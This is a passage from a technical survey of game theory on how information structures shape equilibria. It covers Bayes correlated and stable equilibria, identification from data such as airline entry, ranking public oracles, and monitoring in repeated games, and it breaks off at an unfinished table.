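Higher-order beliefs can still matter in a zero-sum game if there are enough of them. Gensbittel and colleagues constructed an infinite chain of signals that alternate between the two players. Only player 1's first signal depends directly on the state, and every later signal depends directly only on the one before it. Letting each player see only his first signal, then his first two, then his first three, and so on, gives a sequence of structures that does not converge, because any two of them are at least a fixed distance apart. The proof establishes a distance of only $2\cdot10^{-17}$, though Gensbittel and colleagues strongly suspect the true figure is much larger. The result answers a question Jean-François Mertens raised in 1986 about repeated games, and it means that no finite list of structures can approximate all the others. For a single decision maker, by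 contrast, the value always converges as signals are added.

### Games in which everybody gains

Scarsini and colleagues look for games in which information benefits everyone even though the players' payoffs differ. They consider a game $G$ and a structure $S$ that together have a *unique Pareto payoff profile*. This is a list of payoffs, one per player, that some strategies achieve and no other strategies improve on for any player. These payoffs arise in an equilibrium, because no deviation could give anyone more. Any behaviour possible under a coarser structure is also possible under $S$, since players can ignore the additional detail. So no equilibrium under the coarser structure gives any player more than this profile does.

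The investment game satisfies the condition when both firms know demand. Neither firm can get more than 3/2 on average, and both get 3/2 by investing exactly when demand is High. The game also satisfies the condition with the public forecast, where the profile gives each firm 7/8. It fails the condition with private forecasts, because a firm that invests only after "up" gets 19/32 if its partner does the same but 7/8 if its partner always invests, and the partner then gets 3/8. The firms' best equilibrium is still better with private forecasts than with no forecasts, where each gets 1/2, so the condition is sufficient in a given game but not necessary.

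Scarsini and colleagues prove a converse about the range of possible payoffs. For any convex polyhedron of payoff profiles in which no single profile is best for everyone, there is a game and an information structure with that range where some player strictly prefers an equilibrium under a coarser structure to every equilibrium under the original one. So when no profile is best for everyone, the range of payoffs alone can't rule out harmful information.

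When the condition holds, the players' best equilibrium under $S$ is at least as good for everyone as any equilibrium under less information. But the players may not reach that equilibrium. For example, two firms may know demand and still never invest.

### Knowing more and being known to know more

The usual demonstration that information can hurt its owner compares equilibria of two different games, one in which everyone knows the player is informed and one in which everyone knows he is not. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objected to this comparison and argued that both situations belong in a single larger game with incomplete information. In that game, a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium when only his own information becomes finer.

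To see why, suppose that in the card-guessing game player 1 sees the card with probability 1/5, and player 2 never sees it and doesn't know whether he has. He names the true colour if he has seen the card and otherwise guesses at random, so his announcement is wrong with probability 2/5. Player 2 expects 6 · 2/5 = 2.4 from contradicting him and 2 from copying him, so she contradicts. He then gets 6 if he has seen the card and an average of 3 if he hasn't. Seeing the card cannot hurt him in any equilibrium of this larger game, because player 2 responds to his announcement the same way whether or not he has seen it, and he could guess as if he hadn't.

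If the probability that he sees the card rises to 3/5, his announcement is wrong only one time in five. Contradicting him would then be worth 1.2 to player 2, so she copies him instead, and he gets 2 whether or not he has seen the card. Her belief that he is probably informed hurts him just as much when he is uninformed.

Neyman's result applies to a player who can learn something without changing the others' beliefs about what he knows. The usual comparison remains relevant when those beliefs do change, as they do when a firm publicly hires a forecaster or a regulator requires disclosure. The inclusion rankings, like the payoff rankings for common-interest and zero-sum games, compare structures that all players understand, so they combine the effect of learning with the effect of being known to have learned.

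People seem to recognise the second effect. *Strategic Commitment to Forgo Information: Evidence from the Lab* reports experiments in which pairs of participants saw two games, and each could find out for free which one they were about to play. Before playing, each learned whether the other had chosen to find out. The results indicate that participants understood that openly declining the information could lead the other player to cooperate more, and their tendency to decline it matched the predictions for rational players.

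## What observers and designers of information can conclude from the ranking

An economist studying a game from outside usually knows only part of what the players know. If she is sure that they have at least the signals of some structure $S$ but wants to allow for others, she should consider all the Bayes correlated equilibria under $S$ possible. A structure that ranks higher by individual sufficiency has fewer of these equilibria, so her prediction becomes sharper as she assumes the players know more. The prediction holds as long as they know at least as much as she assumes.

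Take again the person who guesses the state with a signal of accuracy $q$. If $x$ and $y$ are his chances of being right in states 0 and 1, he chooses action 1 with probability $\tfrac12(1-x)+\tfrac12 y$. The possible outcomes form a triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(1,2q-1)$ and $(2q-1,1)$. The probability is lowest at the second corner and highest at the third, so

$$\frac{2q-1}{2}\;\le\;\Pr(\text{action }1)\;\le\;\frac{3-2q}{2}.$$

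| Accuracy of his signal | Lowest chance of action 1 | Highest chance of action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| q = 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| q = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

### A designer who wants action 1

The last column also gives the best result for a designer who wants the player to choose action 1 in both states. She can give him further signals that depend on the state, but cannot take away the one he has. Bergemann and Morris suggest finding the Bayes correlated equilibrium she likes best, then working backwards to signals that produce it. Her best attainable chance of action 1 is therefore $(3-2q)/2$.

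If the player knows nothing about the state, he is indifferent and willing to choose 1, so the designer doesn't need to tell him anything. If $q=3/4$, she recommends 0 only when the state and his signal are both 0, and then with probability 2/3. This leaves a player who sees 0 and is told "1" just willing to choose 1, so he chooses 0 with probability ½ · ¾ · ⅔ = 1/4. If $q=1$, nothing she says changes his choice.

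The designer must know the player's signal to do this. If she can neither see it nor ask about it, the best she can do at $q=3/4$ is give him a second, independent signal of the same accuracy. He then chooses 1 unless both signals are 0, which happens with probability 5/16, so her chance of getting action 1 falls from 12/16 to 11/16.

These figures assume that an indifferent player does what the designer wants and, more generally, that the players choose her preferred equilibrium among those her signals allow. With one player, she loses almost nothing without this assumption. She can recommend 0 slightly more often than two times in three, which makes him strictly prefer to follow the recommendation "1" and keeps her chance of action 1 as close to 3/4 as she likes.

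With several players, the designer may be unable to guarantee any chance of the outcome she wants. Suppose she wants both firms in the investment game to invest in either state. If she tells them nothing, both investing is an equilibrium, so her best attainable chance is 1. But never investing is also an equilibrium, whatever signals she gives them, so the chance she can guarantee is 0.

Her method of replacing signals with recommended actions also fails, because it preserves the equilibrium she wants but may introduce others that the original signals excluded. A designer who fears the worst equilibrium therefore cannot restrict herself to recommending actions. She still does no worse when the players start with fewer signals, because she can supply the missing ones herself. Additional equilibria are not a problem for the observer, since her range already covers every equilibrium.

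### Firms that share information about demand

Bergemann and Morris apply the designer's method to a class of games where the choice of equilibrium does not arise, because each information structure they consider has only one. There are so many players that no single one affects the average action $A$. Each player chooses a number according to

$$a_i\;=\;r\,E_i[A]+s\,E_i[\theta]+k,$$

where $E_i$ denotes his expectation and the state $\theta$ is normally distributed. If $r$ is positive, he wants to do more when others do more, and if it is negative, he wants to do less. It must be below 1.

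For example, firms may choose how much to produce when the price is $s\theta+rA+k$, with $r$ negative, and producing $a$ costs $a^2/2$. Before they choose, a trade association collects what each firm knows about demand and reports back. In earlier studies, the association could send only one common report, and firms did best by sharing either nothing or everything.

Let $c$ be the correlation between two firms' outputs and $d$ the correlation between a firm's output and demand. The part of expected profit that depends on information is proportional to

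$$\frac{d^2}{(1-rc)^2},\qquad\text{where } d^2\le c .$$

Firms gain by following demand more closely, but lose when they all expand together and push the price down. For any given $c$, they do best with $d^2=c$, which requires each firm's information to have its own independent noise. If $r=-4$, the expression equals 0.04 under full information, where $c=1$, and reaches its maximum of 0.0625 at $c=1/4$. The association therefore does best by sending each firm a separate, noisy report.

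The association cannot do this if the firms already know too much. Suppose each firm starts with a private signal whose noise has the same variance as demand. Their outputs then have a correlation of 1/2 before the association reports anything, and the expression equals 0.056. Any report would only lower this value, so the association should not report.

### Bounds when signals have a minimum precision

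An observer can easily predict the average action in these games, because its mean is $(k+sE[\theta])/(1-r)$ whatever the players know. The correlations $c$ and $d$ are much harder to predict. If she assumes nothing about the players' information, she can conclude only that $d^2\le c$ and that $d$ has the same sign as $s$. The strength of the interaction, $r$, does not restrict either correlation.

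Now suppose she knows that every player has at least a private signal and a public signal, each equal to $\theta$ plus independent noise. Let $T_x$ and $T_y$ be the variance of the state divided by the variance of the noise in the private and public signals, respectively. Bergemann and Morris's conditions then become

$$T_x\,g^2\le(1-c)\,d^2,\qquad T_y\,g^2\le(1-r)^2(c-d^2)\,d^2,$$

with $g=1-rc-(1-r)d^2$. Each pair of correlations, apart from the extreme cases, comes from exactly one combination of private and public precision. The two inequalities require these precisions to be no lower than the known minimums. Raising either minimum shrinks the set of possible correlations.

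The table gives the lowest possible correlation between two players' actions when the observer knows of only one signal, whose noise has the same variance as the state.

| Interaction | At least a private signal | At least a public signal |
|---|---|---|
| r = −1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| r = 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| r = 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

Players who all see the same public signal may act differently because they also have private information, but they all still respond to the public signal. The more they want to match the average action, the more weight they put on that signal, and the higher the lowest possible correlation between their actions.

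### From behaviour to payoffs

The observer may instead know how people behave and want to learn about their payoffs or the prior. Econometricians call the set of parameter values that fit the data the *identified set*. A value fits under the baseline $S$ if the observed behaviour is a Bayes correlated equilibrium outcome for that value under $S$. If $S$ ranks above $S'$, every outcome possible under $S$ is also possible under $S'$, whatever the parameters, so any value that fits under $S$ also fits under $S'$. Assuming more information therefore gives a smaller identified set.

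Data often show how frequently people take each action, but not the state in which they take it. For example, an analyst can see how often a judge grants bail, but not how often he grants it to defendants who would reoffend. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025), which gives this example, characterises the priors that could explain such frequencies for a single decision maker with given payoffs.

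Suppose the person who guesses the state chooses 1 in 90 per cent of cases, and we want to know the prior probability $p$ of state 1. When he chooses 1, he must believe that state 1 has probability at least 1/2, and when he chooses 0, he must believe that it has probability at most 1/2. The prior is the average of these beliefs, weighted by how often he makes each choice, so it lies between 0.9 · ½ = 0.45 and 0.9 + 0.1 · ½ = 0.95. If he also has a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, then for priors between 1/4 and 3/4 he can choose 1 with probability at most $p+1/4$, which rules out priors below 0.65.

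| Assumed information | Prior, if he may know more | Prior, if he knows exactly this |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.5 |
| A signal that is right 75% of the time | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.75 |
| The state | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The sets in the middle column are nested. The last column assumes that the person has exactly the stated information, as Bayes Nash equilibrium does. A person without signals chooses both actions only if he is indifferent, so the prior must be 0.5. Each of the three assumptions about his information gives a precise prior, and the three priors contradict one another. An analyst who uses the last column and is wrong about the information will therefore be wrong about the prior, whereas the ranges in the middle column remain correct if the person knows more than she assumes.

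In the games with linear responses, Bergemann and Morris suppose that the analyst observes the actions and the state. If each player has a private signal and a public one, both imperfect, and the analyst knows these signals exactly, she can calculate both $r$ and $s$. If she knows nothing about the signals, she can find the sign of $s$ but not the sign of $r$. Actions that follow the state closely may come from players who care a lot about it or from players who are well informed.

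An analyst can infer the sign of $r$ if the minimum signal is precise enough. Suppose the correlation between actions is 0.75 and everyone has read at least the public signal from the table. The correlation would be at least 0.83 without interaction, and higher still with positive $r$, so the analyst can conclude that $r$ is negative.

### Testing what players know

The same reasoning can test assumptions about information. If the two states are known to be equally likely, a person whose signal is at least 75 per cent accurate can choose 1 at most 75 per cent of the time. Someone who chooses 1 in 90 per cent of cases must have a signal that is at most 60 per cent accurate.

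Han and colleagues developed a statistical test of this kind for games whose payoffs are also partly unknown. They test the hypothesis that the true information structure ranks at least as high as a chosen baseline. If the hypothesis is true, the probabilities of the players' actions lie in the baseline's set of Bayes correlated equilibria for at least one value of the payoff parameters.

In their example, two firms consider entering a market. A firm that enters alone earns $\varepsilon_i$, which is uniform between −1 and 1 and independent of the other firm's. If both enter, each earns less by an unknown amount between 0 and 1. Suppose that both firms know both values of $\varepsilon_i$ at baseline. Whenever $\varepsilon_1$ is positive and $\varepsilon_2$ is negative, firm 2 stays out and firm 1, knowing this, enters. Firm 1 must therefore be the only entrant at least 25 per cent of the time,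 whatever the unknown amount.

Suppose that each firm actually knows only its own value, and that the unknown amount is 0.5. Each firm enters when its value exceeds 0.2, which happens with probability 0.4. Firm 1 is the only entrant with probability 0.4 · 0.6 = 0.24, which is incompatible with the baseline. Detecting a difference of one percentage point on its own would take thousands of markets.

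The full test uses all the outcomes together. For every weighted combination of their frequencies, it compares the observed value with the largest value that the baseline allows, and takes the largest excess relative to its standard error. Han and colleagues repeatedly resample the data to estimate how large an excess chance alone could produce, and they reject the baseline only if the observed excess is too large for every possible value of the payoff parameters.

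They applied the test to US airlines, using 1,810 routes from the first quarter of 2019 with an American, Delta or United hub at one or both ends. They grouped the airlines on each route into three players: the hub airline, which served 42.5 per cent of the routes; the major airlines without a hub there, which served 15.2 per cent; and the remaining carriers, such as Southwest and JetBlue, which served 79.8 per cent. They sorted the routes into 16 types by market size and the strength of each player's presence at the airports.

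Economists already knew that hubs lower costs and attract passengers. Han and colleagues asked whether hubs also give an airline better information about its rivals. Under their baseline, the hub airline knows the unobserved part of all three players' profits, while the others know only their own. After correcting for the number of tests, they rejected this baseline at the 5 per cent level for seven of the 16 market types. (Their introduction reports two rejections under the stricter Bonferroni correction, but the p-values in their results give seven under either correction.) Six of the seven were types of large market, and the other was small markets where all three players had a strong presence.

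Han and colleagues conclude that hub airlines probably know less about their rivals than the baseline assumes. The rejections alone do not establish this, because the true structure may instead be unranked against the baseline. For example, the baseline assumes that the other airlines know their own profits exactly. If they do not, the test may reject the baseline even though the hub airline is very well informed. Han and colleagues prefer their explanation because the rejections occur mostly in large, competitive markets, where the hub airline and the smaller carriers often enter together. This pattern is suggestive, but their interpretation relies on a judgement about how a better-informed hub airline would behave.

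Failing to reject a baseline is even weaker evidence. The hypothesis that the hub airline knows everyone's profits is also true if every airline knows them, in which case the hub has no advantage. An analyst can separate these cases by testing a series of baselines from the most informative to the least, and stopping at the first one that the data do not reject. Since each baseline implies all the later ones, testing each at the 5 per cent level keeps the risk of any false rejection at 5 per cent. If the data reject complete information for everyone but not for the hub alone, the case for an advantage is stronger. The method cannot test whether information lies between two baselines, because Bayes correlated equilibrium always allows the players to know more.

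### Auctions and observed decisions

Tamer and colleagues use the same approach to infer from bids how much bidders value the item for sale. For each candidate distribution of values, a linear program checks whether some information could have led to the observed bids. They also use a single linear program to find the highest and lowest possible revenue under different auction rules. It combines the equilibrium conditions of the old and new auctions, without assuming that bidders have the same information in both. They illustrate the method with auctions of offshore oil leases.

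In many markets, firms can see what their rivals have done and change their minds. Koh (2023), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, therefore proposed *Bayes stable equilibrium*, in which the mediator announces the whole action profile publicly. Each player must still want to follow his part after seeing his own signal and everybody's recommended action:

$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i}}\psi(\theta)\,\pi(t\mid\theta)\,\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)\,\big[u_i(a,\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

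This sum holds the others' actions fixed, because player $i$ has seen them, whereas the obedience condition for Bayes correlated equilibrium averages over them. In Chicken, seeing the other player's action rules out the recommendation "both yield". Every Bayes stable equilibrium is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, and the set of Bayes stable equilibria again shrinks when players have more information. That set may be empty, as in matching pennies, where one player always wants to change his action.

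Koh applied this to the decisions of McDonald's and Burger King about where to operate in the United States. With no assumption about what the chains know, the identified set was too large to be useful, while under some common assumptions no parameter values fitted the data. Results were informative under the intermediate assumption that McDonald's knows at least the unobserved part of its own profits, while Burger King may know nothing. Under the same informational assumptions, the identified sets had at most 5 per cent of their volume under Bayes correlated equilibrium. This added precision is reliable only if conditions last long enough, and changing course is cheap enough, for the chains to have settled on decisions they do not regret.

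### Limits on what players can know

All these methods set a minimum on the players' information but no maximum, so they allow perfect foresight even where nobody could have it. Brooks and colleagues extended the theory to include a maximum.

A minimum affects which outcomes the players will accept but not which they can bring about. Brooks and colleagues looked for maximums that do the reverse. Under such a maximum, the equilibrium outcomes would be exactly those that are feasible within the limit and satisfy obedience.

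Some sets of information structures lack this property. For example, the analyst might allow only the structure in which each player sees one of two coins exactly, and the two coins together reveal the state. The players could add noise to their coins and match their actions to the state three-quarters of the time. That outcome is feasible and satisfies obedience, but it is not an equilibrium when the players remember their exact coins.

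Brooks and colleagues proved that the property holds in every game exactly when the set is *individual garbling complete*. This means that whenever the players separately garble their signals in one of the set's structures, some structure in the set can faithfully reproduce the result, in Gossner's sense. The set of exact coins and all their garblings satisfies this condition.

The condition is sufficient because, in any feasible outcome that satisfies obedience, the recommended actions can be treated as signals that are a garbling of some structure in the set. By the condition, a structure in the set can faithfully reproduce these signals, which preserves the equilibrium in which everyone follows them. If the condition fails, some garbling has no faithful reproduction in the set. A game in which players report the garbled signals and may place side bets then has an outcome that is feasible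 and obedient but not an equilibrium under any structure in the set.

One practical way to set a maximum is to limit how strongly the players' actions may depend on the state. Brooks and colleagues show that a large family of statistical measures gives sets with the required property. The family includes mutual information and the total variation distance between the joint distribution of actions and states and the distribution that would result if the two were independent.

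For the person who guesses the state, a total variation limit of 0.3 means that he is right at most 80 per cent of the time. If he also has a signal that is right 75 per cent of the time, the possible outcomes satisfy

$$1.5\;\le\;x+y\;\le\;1.6 .$$

The area of the set falls from 0.125 to 0.045. The limit does not affect the designer who wants action 1, because her best outcome has $x+y=1.5$, which is within the limit. For a designer who wants the player to be right, the best result falls from 100 per cent to 80 per cent.

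Suppose the limit in the investment game is 0.25, which is how strongly actions depend on the state when both firms follow a public forecast that is right three times in four. In the best outcome, both firms always invest under High demand and invest half the time under Low. Each firm then gets 1, compared with 3/2 without a limit and 7/8 from following the forecast. The firms can do better than with the forecast because the limit restricts how much they know about demand but not which mistakes they make.

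Payoffs here can be written as linear in the state, so such a limit has the same effect as replacing the state's prior distribution with a less spread-out one that has the same mean. This generalises treating the best possible forecast as the state. The analyst can consider every forecast within the limit instead of choosing one, though she still has to justify the limit and the measure. Brooks and colleagues mostly assume no minimum on information, and only briefly discuss how to combine a minimum with a maximum.

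## Exact matching of equilibrium sets, and repeated play

A larger set of equilibria may include bad ones, so Lagziel and colleagues replace inclusion with equality. They compare public information providers, which they call oracles. One oracle dominates another if, in every game, it can produce exactly the set of equilibrium outcomes that the other produces.

The players already have private information, which stays fixed throughout the comparison. It divides the states into groups, and each player knows which of his groups contains the true state. An oracle has its own division of the states. Before play, it makes a public announcement according to a known rule $\tau$, which can depend only on the group the oracle sees. Oracle 1 dominates oracle 2 if, for every game $G$ and every rule $\tau_2$ available to oracle 2, oracle 1 has a rule $\tau_1$ with

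$$E(G,\tau_1)\;=\;E(G,\tau_2),$$

where $E$ is the set of Bayes Nash outcomes.

An oracle that knows more can satisfy equality because it chooses what to announce and can always say less. This works even though Nash inclusion fails whenever two structures lead to different belief hierarchies. A forecaster who may keep quiet therefore dominates one who knows nothing, although the structures with and without the forecast are unranked. The dominating oracle may also have announcements that lead to bad equilibria, but it doesn't have to make them.

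A weaker definition would let oracle 1 use different announcements to reproduce different equilibria of the same game. This definition would suit an oracle that could choose which equilibrium is played, but Lagziel and colleagues think an oracle usually cannot. They leave open whether the two definitions ever rank oracles differently.

### Two bands and a storm

Their example has two rock bands that arrive in the same city, where a storm will come either today or tomorrow. Each band chooses a day for its concert. There are 200,000 fans, who pay 20 dollars each and attend at most one concert. A concert costs 500,000 dollars, or twice that if more than 75,000 people come. Storms keep most fans away. The resulting profits, in millions of dollars, are:

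| | Other band plays on the dry day | Other band plays on the stormy day |
|---|---|---|
| Play on the dry day | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| Play on the stormy day | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The dry day is better whatever the other band does. If both bands know which day that is, both choose it and each earns 1 million dollars. If only band 1 knows, and band 2 thinks the two days equally likely to be dry, band 2 has to guess. Band 2 then expects to earn ½·1 − ½·0.1 = 0.45 million dollars, while band 1 expects ½·1 + ½·2.6 = 1.8 million.

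There are four equally likely states. The storm comes today in $n_1$ and $n_2$, and tomorrow in $s_1$ and $s_2$. The subscripts affect only what people know. Two forecasters act as the oracles.

| | Groups of states |
|---|---|
| Band 1 | $\{n_1,s_2\}$, $\{n_2,s_1\}$ |
| Band 2 | $\{n_1\}$, $\{s_1\}$, $\{n_2,s_2\}$ |
| Forecaster 1 | $\{n_1,s_1\}$, $\{n_2\}$, $\{s_2\}$ |
| Forecaster 2 | $\{n_1,n_2\}$, $\{s_1,s_2\}$ |

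Suppose first that announcements cannot be random, so forecaster 2 can only reveal the day of the storm or say nothing useful. Forecaster 1 can achieve the same, because the bands can work out the day by combining his full report with what they already know. But he can also announce only whether the state is in $\{n_1,s_1\}$ or in $\{n_2,s_2\}$. This tells band 1 the day in every state and tells band 2 nothing new. In $n_2$ and $s_2$, the bands then expect 1.8 million and 450,000 dollars, which forecaster 2 cannot produce.

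The bands' expected profits before they learn anything are as follows.

| Announcement | Band 1 | Band 2 | Who can make it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 850,000 | 1,525,000 | Both forecasters |
| The day of the storm | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Both forecasters |
| $\{n_1,s_1\}$ or $\{n_2,s_2\}$ | 1,400,000 | 725,000 | Forecaster 1 |

Full disclosure gives the lowest total, because the bands then always compete for the same dry day. Forecaster 1 still dominates forecaster 2, because dominance depends on which equilibrium sets an oracle can produce, not on whether the players like them.

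Lagziel and colleagues prove that, when announcements are not random, oracle 1 dominates oracle 2 if and only if it is *individually more informative*. This means that for each announcement rule of oracle 2, oracle 1 has a rule that leaves every player with the same information as oracle 2's rule does, once the player combines the announcement with what he already knew. The condition is sufficient because a game has the same equilibria when every player has the same information.

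To show that it is necessary, they construct a game in which any difference in information changes a player's payoff. Suppose a player learns from oracle 2's announcement that the state is one of three equally likely ones, and not a fourth. He assigns the numbers 1, 2 and 3 to the three states and earns the number he gave to the true one, so he expects 2 whatever order he chooses. If he also learned whether the true state was the third, he could give the highest numbers to the states still possible and expect 8/3. If he could not rule out the fourth state, he would risk a huge fine for numbering a group that does not contain the true state. His payoff therefore rises with more information and falls with less, so only an exact match reproduces it.

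The result depends on what the players already know. Suppose there are four states, and all players know whether the true one is in $\{1,2\}$ or $\{3,4\}$. Then an oracle that learns only whether the state is in $\{1,2,3\}$ or $\{4\}$ can do everything that one that learns which of $\{1,2\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{4\}$ contains the state can do, because the players can tell state 3 from states 1 and 2 themselves. For players without private information, the second oracle would be strictly more useful.

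### Random announcements

A *common-knowledge component* is a smallest set of states for which the players always commonly know whether it contains the true state. In the bands' example, all four states form one component, because band 1 considers $s_2$ possible in $n_1$, band 2 considers $n_2$ possible in $s_2$, and band 1 considers $s_1$ possible in $n_2$.

Lagziel and colleagues prove that when announcements may be random and there is only one component, oracle 1 dominates oracle 2 if and only if oracle 1's partition refines oracle 2's, meaning that oracle 1 can tell apart any two states that oracle 2 can. Neither forecaster can tell apart every pair of states that the other can, so neither dominates once randomisation is possible.

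Forecaster 1 can no longer match forecaster 2 if forecaster 2 announces "today" with probability 3/4 when the storm is coming today and 1/4 when it is coming tomorrow. For band 1, this announcement is three times as likely in $n_1$ as in $s_2$, and in $n_2$ as in $s_1$. For band 2, it is three times as likely in $n_2$ as in $s_2$. Forecaster 1 cannot distinguish $n_1$ from $s_1$, so he must make any announcement with the same probability $a$ in both. Let $b$ and $c$ be its probabilities in $n_2$ and $s_2$. To match these ratios, he would need $a=3c$, $b=3a$ and $b=3c$, but the first two equations imply $b=9c$. The announcement "tomorrow" raises the same problem with the ratios inverted.

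Within one component, the players' overlapping information links all the states, so their beliefs determine the ratio of an announcement's probabilities in any two states. If an oracle cannot distinguish two states, this ratio is always 1 for its announcements. The other oracle can choose a different ratio if it can distinguish them.

Lagziel and colleagues use a *game of beliefs* to turn such a mismatch into a difference in equilibrium payoffs. Suppose two players are each meant to assign probability 3/4 to one state and 1/4 to another. Each player names a state. If he is right, he wins 4/3 for the first state or 4 for the second, and the other player loses twice that amount. With the intended beliefs, either choice wins 1 on average, so the players' payoffs total −2. A player who puts 90 per cent on the first state can expect to win 1.2 by naming it, and one who puts 60 per cent on it can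 expect to win 1.6 by naming the second. Any unintended belief raises a player's expected winnings and lowers the total payoff, so equilibrium payoffs reach their maximum total of −2 only if both players hold the intended beliefs. A preliminary stage extends the test to all the beliefs that an announcement rule can produce. In this stage, the players report the announcement and their beliefs, and pay a large fine if the reports are inconsistent.

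### Information loops

With more than one component, refinement within each component is necessary for dominance but may not be sufficient. Suppose there are four equally likely states. Player 1 cannot tell state 1 from state 2, player 2 cannot tell state 3 from state 4, and each player can identify every other state. The components are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3,4\}$. Oracle 1 learns whether the state is in $\{1,4\}$ or $\{2,3\}$, and oracle 2 learns whether it is in $\{1,3\}$ or $\{2,4\}$. Each oracle can fully inform the players in either component.

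Suppose oracle 2 says "maybe" with probability 1/2 in states 1 and 3 and with probability 3/4 in states 2 and 4, and otherwise reveals the group it saw. After "maybe", player 1 puts probability 3/5 on state 2 if the state is in the first component, and player 2 puts probability 3/5 on state 4 if it is in the second. To give player 1 the same belief, oracle 1 needs an announcement that is 1.5 times as likely in state 2 as in state 1. But oracle 1 cannot distinguish state 2 from state 3 or state 1 from state 4, so this announcement is also 1.5 times as likely in state 3 as in state 4. Player 2 would then put probability 3/5 on state 3, a belief he never holds under oracle 2's rule.

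Lagziel and colleagues call the path from 1 to 4, 3, 2 and back to 1 an *information loop*. It moves between components through states that the oracle cannot tell apart, and it enters and leaves each component at different states. Every announcement that oracle 1 makes with positive probability in all four states satisfies

$$\frac{\tau_1(1)}{\tau_1(2)}\cdot\frac{\tau_1(3)}{\tau_1(4)}=1,$$

where $\tau_1(\theta)$ is its probability in state $\theta$. For oracle 2's "maybe", the product is (2/3)·(2/3) = 4/9. The loop thus prevents oracle 1 from choosing freely what to reveal in one component once it has chosen what to reveal in the other.

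If oracle 1 has no loops, refinement within each component is enough for dominance. If there are exactly two components, the only further condition is that oracle 2's announcements always give a product of 1 around each of oracle 1's loops. The general case with three or more components is still open. However, Lagziel and colleagues have shown that two oracles dominate each other exactly when their partitions agree within every component and their loops match. Mutual dominance is the counterpart for oracles of outcome equivalence between fixed structures.

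### Monitoring that rewards patience

The signals discussed so far arrive before anyone acts. When the same players meet repeatedly, they may also receive signals about what others did earlier, and can reward or punish one another for it. Better information can then enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs even if players learn nothing from it about an uncertain state.

Suppose two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each period, both get 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets −1. They see a public signal, either good or bad, but not each other's actions. The signal is bad with probability $e$ if both cooperated and with probability $1-e$ otherwise. A payoff in the next period is worth $\delta$ times the same payoff now, where $\delta$ is the *discount factor*.

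Consider the following plan. The players cooperate until a bad signal arrives. They then toss a public coin with probability $\alpha$ of coming up "punish", in which case both defect forever. Let $v$ be each player's payoff from the plan, expressed as an average per period. Then

$$v=(1-\delta)\,2+\delta(1-\alpha e)\,v .$$

Defecting once brings a gain of 1 now but raises the probability of a bad signal by $1-2e$. The mildest punishment that deters defection satisfies $\delta\alpha(1-2e)v=1-\delta$, and substituting this into the first equation gives

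$$v\;=\;2-\frac{e}{1-2e}.$$

With $e=0.3$, each player gets 1.25. The punishment probability $\alpha$ cannot exceed 1, so $\delta$ must be at least 2/3.

Now suppose the players see nothing in four periods out of five, but in the fifth they get a signal that is wrong only 10 per cent of the time. Bad signals arrive a fifth as often whatever the players do, so the players must punish each one more severely. These effects cancel, so the payoff is 2 − 0.1/0.8 = 1.875, provided that $\delta$ is at least 10/13, or about 0.77. At a discount factor of 0.7, this plan sustains cooperation only with the frequent, less accurate signal, but at 0.8 the rare, accurate signal is better.

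Blackwell's order does not rank these two signals. No garbling can make a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time right 90 per cent of the time. Nor can the rare signal imitate the frequent one, because players who replaced silence with a coin toss would be right only 58 per cent of the time. Kim and Obara (2025), in *Asymptotic value of monitoring structures in stochastic games*, introduced a weaker relation that ranks the rare signal higher. Let $f(y\mid a)$ be the probability of public signal $y$ after actions $a$ under one monitoring structure, and $f'(y'\mid a)$ the corresponding probability under another. The first is a *weighted garbling* of the second if there are weights $\gamma(y')\ge 0$ and a random rule $\varphi$ such that

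$$f(y\mid a)\;=\;\sum_{y'}\gamma(y')\,\varphi(y\mid y')\,f'(y'\mid a)\quad\text{for every } y \text{ and } a.$$

The weights cannot depend on the players' actions. If they all equal 1, this is an ordinary garbling. In the example, good and bad signals have weight 5, silence has weight 0, and the rule reverses the signal one time in four, which gives an accuracy of ¾·0.9 + ¼·0.1 = 0.7. Silence is equally likely whatever the players do, so very patient players lose nothing by ignoring silent periods and waiting for the next signal.

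Kim and Obara's theorem concerns *perfect public equilibria*, in which strategies depend only on what everyone has seen and no player gains by deviating after any public history. As players become arbitrarily patient, the set of payoffs from these equilibria is at least as large under the structure that ranks higher by weighted garbling. The theorem holds for any payoffs in the underlying game, as long as the limiting set under the lower-ranked structure has as many dimensions as there are players.

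In 1992, Kandori used ordinary garbling to prove a similar result for repeated games with a fixed discount factor. Kim and Obara explain that after each of the more informative signals, the players can promise one another the average of the future payoffs that would have followed the corresponding garbled signals. This leaves the incentives to cooperate unchanged. The players can use a public coin to do this averaging. No player gains by remembering the original signal, because everyone sees it and nobody acts on it.

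The argument fails in stochastic games, where the situation changes from period to period. The new situation both gives evidence about past actions and determines which rewards and punishments are available. A structure that is more informative in Blackwell's sense can therefore shrink the set of equilibrium payoffs at a fixed discount factor. Kim and Obara show that this problem disappears in the limit for payoffs the players can sustain from every starting situation.

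In one example, two situations are equally likely each period, whatever the players do. One public signal is right two times in three. The other is right three times in four if the first situation comes next, and with probability $2/3-\varepsilon$ if the second comes next. Blackwell's order ranks the second signal higher only if $\varepsilon$ is at most 1/12. Weighted garbling ranks it higher even at $\varepsilon=1/6$, where it is worthless half the time.

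If monitoring already lets patient players sustain every feasible payoff that gives each player at least what he can guarantee himself, a better signal does not let them sustain any more. Kim and Obara's order also does not apply to news about the future. They cite a model by Kloosterman in which players see each other's actions, and a more accurate public signal about the next period's situation can reduce what the players can sustain.

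### Why players may do better without seeing everything

Private signals about past actions raise a further difficulty, because a player who knows exactly what happened may also know when she would gain by cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2017) illustrate this in *Bounding equilibrium payoffs in repeated games with private monitoring* with the following two-player game, repeated with a discount factor of 1/6. Player 1 chooses the column, and her payoff comes first in each cell.

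| | U | D | T | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
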